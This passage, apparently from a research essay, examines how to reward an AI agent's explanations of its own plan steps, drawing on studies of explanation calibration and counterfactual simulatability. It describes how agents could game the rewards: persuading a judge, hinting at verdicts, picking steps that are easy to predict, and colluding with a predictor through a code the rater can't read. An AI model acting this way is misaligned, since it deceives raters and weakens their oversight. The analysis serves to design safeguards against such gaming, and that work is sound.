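The closest test is *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). People decided whether a short Reddit post was written by a person or rewritten by a model. Each explanation listed features to look for but gave no verdict. The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who were right only 51.3% of the time.

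From these decisions, they trained a simulator to predict how people would respond to a given post and explanation. They froze it and used it to train Qwen 3.6, an open model, to write new explanations. If the simulator gave a probability $q_\phi$ that a reader would decide correctly, the reward was

$$\max(1+\log q_\phi,\,-5)$$

with small penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model. A 90% chance of a correct decision earns about 0.9, whereas a 10% chance earns −1.3. An explanation that confidently misleads readers therefore costs much more than an uninformative one.

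In a new test with 693 people, the estimated accuracy was 63.7%. It was 51.0% with explanations trained on a model judge's preferences, and 55.1% when decisions simulated by a language model replaced the human decisions, so data from real readers seems to matter.

This is encouraging evidence that the choice of reward can change whether explanations help people decide. But the comparison had no group without explanations, so the final test doesn't show how much they helped. A correct decision also doesn't prove that the explanation taught the reader anything, because the model could learn to recognize AI-written posts and hint at its verdict. For example, Shu and colleagues point out that calling the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" a neatly balanced contrast suggests an AI wrote it, while calling the same words informal and emotional suggests a person did.

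The model in their study explained someone else's text and received no reward for which answer readers chose. A planning agent, by contrast, explains its own step and is also rewarded when that step is approved. With separate rewards, the agent is no longer rewarded directly for a favourable explanation, but both rewards still train the same weights. It is also easy to recreate the conflict by mistake. If the algorithm credits $q$ to the choice of step as well as to the text, the agent will learn to choose steps that are easy to explain accurately, even when a better step is harder to explain.

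Developers may be unable to build practice tasks with known values for the plans that raters understand least, and an agent may explain itself accurately on practice tasks but less accurately elsewhere. A judge without the right answers could cover more tasks, but the agent could then earn the accuracy reward by persuading that judge.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

An intention is easier to score than the value of a plan, because someone can compare the intention with what the agent does. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls the underlying idea counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a model's answer and explanation, and tries to infer how the same model would answer other questions. The explanation is precise if it leads to correct guesses, and general if it allows guesses about questions beyond the original. The person can decline to guess when the explanation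 gives no basis for a guess.

A correct guess doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the answer may have been predictable without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor guess first without the explanation and then with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with people and with language models. Both papers use predictions to evaluate explanations of answers, so applying this method to rewards for multi-step plans would extend their work.

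For a plan, the predictor could estimate the chance of the agent's next action $a_2$ before and after reading explanation $m$:

$$q = \log P(a_2 \mid s, a_1, m) - \log P(a_2 \mid s, a_1)$$

Suppose half of all agents that split the table go on to rewrite the queries, so the predictor starts with an estimate of 50%. The explanation "Next I will rewrite the queries" raises that estimate to 90%. The reward for the explanation is about 0.59 if the agent does rewrite them and −1.61 if it doesn't, so the average reward is positive only if the agent follows through more than 73% of the time. The explanation "I will take care of the page afterwards" leaves the estimate at 50% and gets no reward.

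A separate prediction score gives the agent a reason to forecast its actions accurately, which step ratings alone don't, but it doesn't test whether those actions will work. An agent that accurately announces a harmful plan still gets a good prediction score, so the rater has to reject the step. The predictor should be frozen, because if it is trained together with the agent, the two could learn a code that the rater can't understand.

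If the agent's real next action determines $q$, part of the reward for step 1 depends on step 2. This carries the same danger as any outcome-dependent reward, even if the algorithm credits $q$ only to the explanation. An explanation that remains visible to the agent can influence its next action, so the agent gains from writing text that makes that action easy to predict. It might commit to pointing the page at the newest month's table, since this crude shortcut is easier to predict than rewriting four queries.

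Hiding the explanation from the agent at later steps removes that route. But the agent can't deliberately follow a plan it no longer sees, so a developer may have to choose between using the explanation to test the agent's forecast and using it to hold the agent to its plan.

Developers can avoid part of this conflict by sampling continuations. After step 1, they could run 20 frozen copies of the agent in an isolated test system without showing them the explanation. If 14 copies rewrite the queries, a predictor who has read the explanation should put the chance of a rewrite at about 70%. The explanation can't change what the copies do, and later events in the real project can't change the explanation's score. The real agent can still see its plan at the next step.

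The step still affects the copies, so the algorithm must not credit the step with the prediction score. Otherwise the agent would learn to create situations in which its behaviour is easy to predict. Scoring predictability is safer than scoring the copies' success, because the agent earns nothing extra when a hidden hack works. But because the weights are shared, the prediction reward could still affect the agent's steps, and the copies may behave differently from an agent that has its plan in view. For actions such as emailing a supplier, the test system would also need believable replies from the supplier.

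### Capping what an explanation can add

Developers could also limit how much any explanation can raise the reward for a step. As an illustration, with $r_0$ for the blind rating and $r_1$ for the explained rating, let the reward be

$$r = r_0 + \min(k,\; r_1-r_0)$$

where $k$ is the cap. With a cap of 2, the credulous rater's 7.4 for the database step shrinks to 0.9 + 2, or 2.9, so the step loses to the cache at 4. The cap must exceed 3.1 for splitting the table to win, whether the explanation is true or false.

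A cap therefore limits how far a chosen step's blind rating can fall below the alternative's, whether the plan is honest or not. If blind ratings are right on average, a cap of 2 limits the average loss from persuasion to about 2 per choice. A step with a blind rating of 2.5 could still rise to 4.5 and beat the cache, for an average loss of 1.5. The cap would also rule out first steps that look much worse than the alternative, including some that begin the best plans.

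Once an explanation has added 2 points, making it more persuasive earns nothing further. The agent would still gain by making the step itself look better, because the cap doesn't apply to the blind rating.

When an explanation lowers the rating, the rule lowers the reward by the same amount, so an honest warning can still reduce the reward. Ignoring these reductions would be worse, because the agent could disclose a serious danger and keep its blind rating. Developers could instead let the warning lower the step's reward but exclude the explanation from the training update.

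The cap could also depend on evidence. Developers might allow 2 points for an unverified plan and 5 after the billing program has run successfully on a copy of the split tables. The database step could then earn up to 5.9 points, enough to outscore the cache, but only after the plan passed a test that the agent's wording can't influence.
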